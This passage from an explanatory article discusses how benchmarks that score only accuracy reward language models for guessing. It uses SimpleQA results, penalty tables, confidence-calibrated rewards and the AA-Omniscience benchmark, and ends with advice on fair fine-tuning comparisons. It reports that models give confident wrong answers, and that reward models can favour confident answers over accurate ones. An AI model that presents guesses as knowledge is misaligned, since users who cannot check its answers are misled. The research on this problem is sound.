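The same four researchers give an example in a later version of the argument, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026). On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% wrongly. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly, and gave no answer to the rest. Applying the rule to these figures gives the following scores per 100 questions:

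| Penalty for a wrong answer | Confidence needed to answer | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 20.6 | 16.0 |
| 1 | 50% | −56.2 | −4.8 |
| 3 | 75% | −209.8 | −46.4 |
| 9 | 90% | −670.6 | −171.2 |

A penalty of only 0.1 would put GPT-5-mini ahead. With a penalty of 1 or more, a model that always said "I don't know" would beat both.

However, the instructions for these models included no penalty, so the models could not adjust to one. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the scoring rule in the question, which they call an open rubric. When the instructions said that only correct answers earned credit, GPT-5-mini's accuracy rose to 21.8%, slightly above o4-mini's 20.2%. Its earlier score had understated its knowledge because it had declined to guess.

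One simple way to reduce hallucinations is to have a model answer each question twice and abstain if its answers disagree. In tests on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, this check lowered accuracy by 3 to 13 points under ordinary grading. When wrong answers carried a stated penalty of 1 point, it raised every model's score by 3 to 12 points per 100 questions.

But the check also raised scores by 7 to 23 points when the researchers subtracted the same penalty without telling the models, so the penalty alone was enough to favor the check. Stating the penalty is still useful because it shows whether a model can adjust its caution to the stakes. None of the four models did this well. Without the check, all of them scored below zero at stated penalties of 3 and 9.

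### Replies to the argument

Changing the grading cannot restore knowledge that fine-tuning has damaged. Kaplan and colleagues studied this kind of error. If Student A has come to favor "Belmopan" strongly, it may give that answer even when wrong answers are heavily penalized. A penalty would at least make the damage visible when the developer compares versions.

The incentive to guess also isn't overwhelming. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini even though it was less accurate than o4-mini on SimpleQA, and several developers train their models to refuse. The argument explains why accuracy scores discourage caution, but not how much of any model's guessing they cause. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) extends the argument to the reward models used in reinforcement learning, which can favor detailed and confident answers over accurate ones.

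Kalai and colleagues concede that real users rarely state how confident an answer should be, and that sorting replies into right, wrong and abstaining leaves out hedged answers such as "I would guess Punta Gorda".

One alternative is to have the model answer and state its confidence. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) use reinforcement learning with a reward that combines correctness with a Brier score, the squared difference between the stated confidence and the result:

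reward = c − (q − c)²

Here c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence. A student with a 25% chance of naming a painter's birthplace scores an average of 0.25 − 0.75 = −0.5 if it claims to be certain, and 0.25 − 0.19 = 0.06 if it says 25%. It scores best by stating the true probability. The student still guesses, but the user learns how far to trust the guess, though some users would ignore the warning. Kalai and colleagues object to relying on such measures alone, because a model that was always wrong and always reported 0% confidence would be perfectly calibrated.

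### A current benchmark that counts abstentions

*AA-Omniscience* (2025) introduced a benchmark of factual questions in areas such as law, health and software engineering, with a penalty for wrong answers. The current version, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, appeared in October 2026. Its net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, which is the scoring rule with a penalty of 1. It also reports a hallucination rate:

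wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + abstentions)

Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest net score, 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68%. The published figures are enough to work out roughly how the first and third models differ:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Partial answer or abstention | Net score | Hallucination rate |
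|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 37% | 54 | 11% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 46 | 69% |

Fable 5.1 gives more right answers than Carbon but more than four times as many wrong ones. Carbon is probably the better choice for someone who can't easily check the answers, though someone who can might prefer Fable 5.1.

The hallucination rate is misleading by itself, because a model can lower it by declining to answer nearly every question. On the benchmark's previous version, Artificial Analysis listed the lowest rate, 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model. Scores from the two versions aren't comparable, because the new one leaves out questions that had become too easy.

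A developer can run the benchmark's public questions on a fine-tuned model. Across 86 models, net scores on the public and private questions differed by an average of only 0.2 points. To tell forgetting from guessing, the developer also has to run the base model, because the benchmark doesn't record what a given model knew before fine-tuning.

### Making the comparison fair

Filtering out unknown facts usually changes other things too, such as the number of examples, so the developer should also train a model on a random subset of the same size, for the same number of steps. Si and colleagues did not do this when they tested NOVA.

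The number of refusals in the training data matters at least as much. Cutting the refusals in Recall Rewrite's training data from 302 to 100 lowered its FActScore on biographies from 76.4 to 49.7. With refused requests excluded, the score fell from 52.4 to about 42. If one method adds refusals and another doesn't, the difference in their scores largely reflects the refusals, so both training sets should contain the same number of them.

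Answers should also be similar in length, unlike those in Becker and colleagues' test of the share of known claims. A developer can control for length by randomly removing as many claims from each answer as the filter removed, then having the same model rewrite the rest. If the filtered version still does better, the difference can't be due to shorter answers or the rewriting model's style.

The facts in the final test should not be used to set the filter. If someone tries five thresholds and keeps the one that produces the best biographies, its score will be partly luck, so they need to test it again on biographies of different people. The test should also leave out people and places that appear in the training answers, so that the model can't score well by memorizing those answers.

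Small differences between models are hard to interpret without repeated training runs. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Recall Rewrite scored 2.3 points below standard SFT. It failed 102 problems that the standard model solved, and solved 71 that the standard model failed. If the two models were equally good at such problems, a split at least this uneven would occur only about 2% of the time. Neither model refused any problems, so refusals don't explain the gap. Becker and colleagues attribute it to random variation in training, which is plausible, but checking this would require training each version several times with different random seeds.

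Finally, the test prompts should resemble the requests the model will receive. In both of their tests of long answers, Becker and colleagues ask the model to describe one named person, place or thing. A developer building an assistant for tax questions or travel plans should write a few hundred prompts about taxes or travel and check the answers in the same way.
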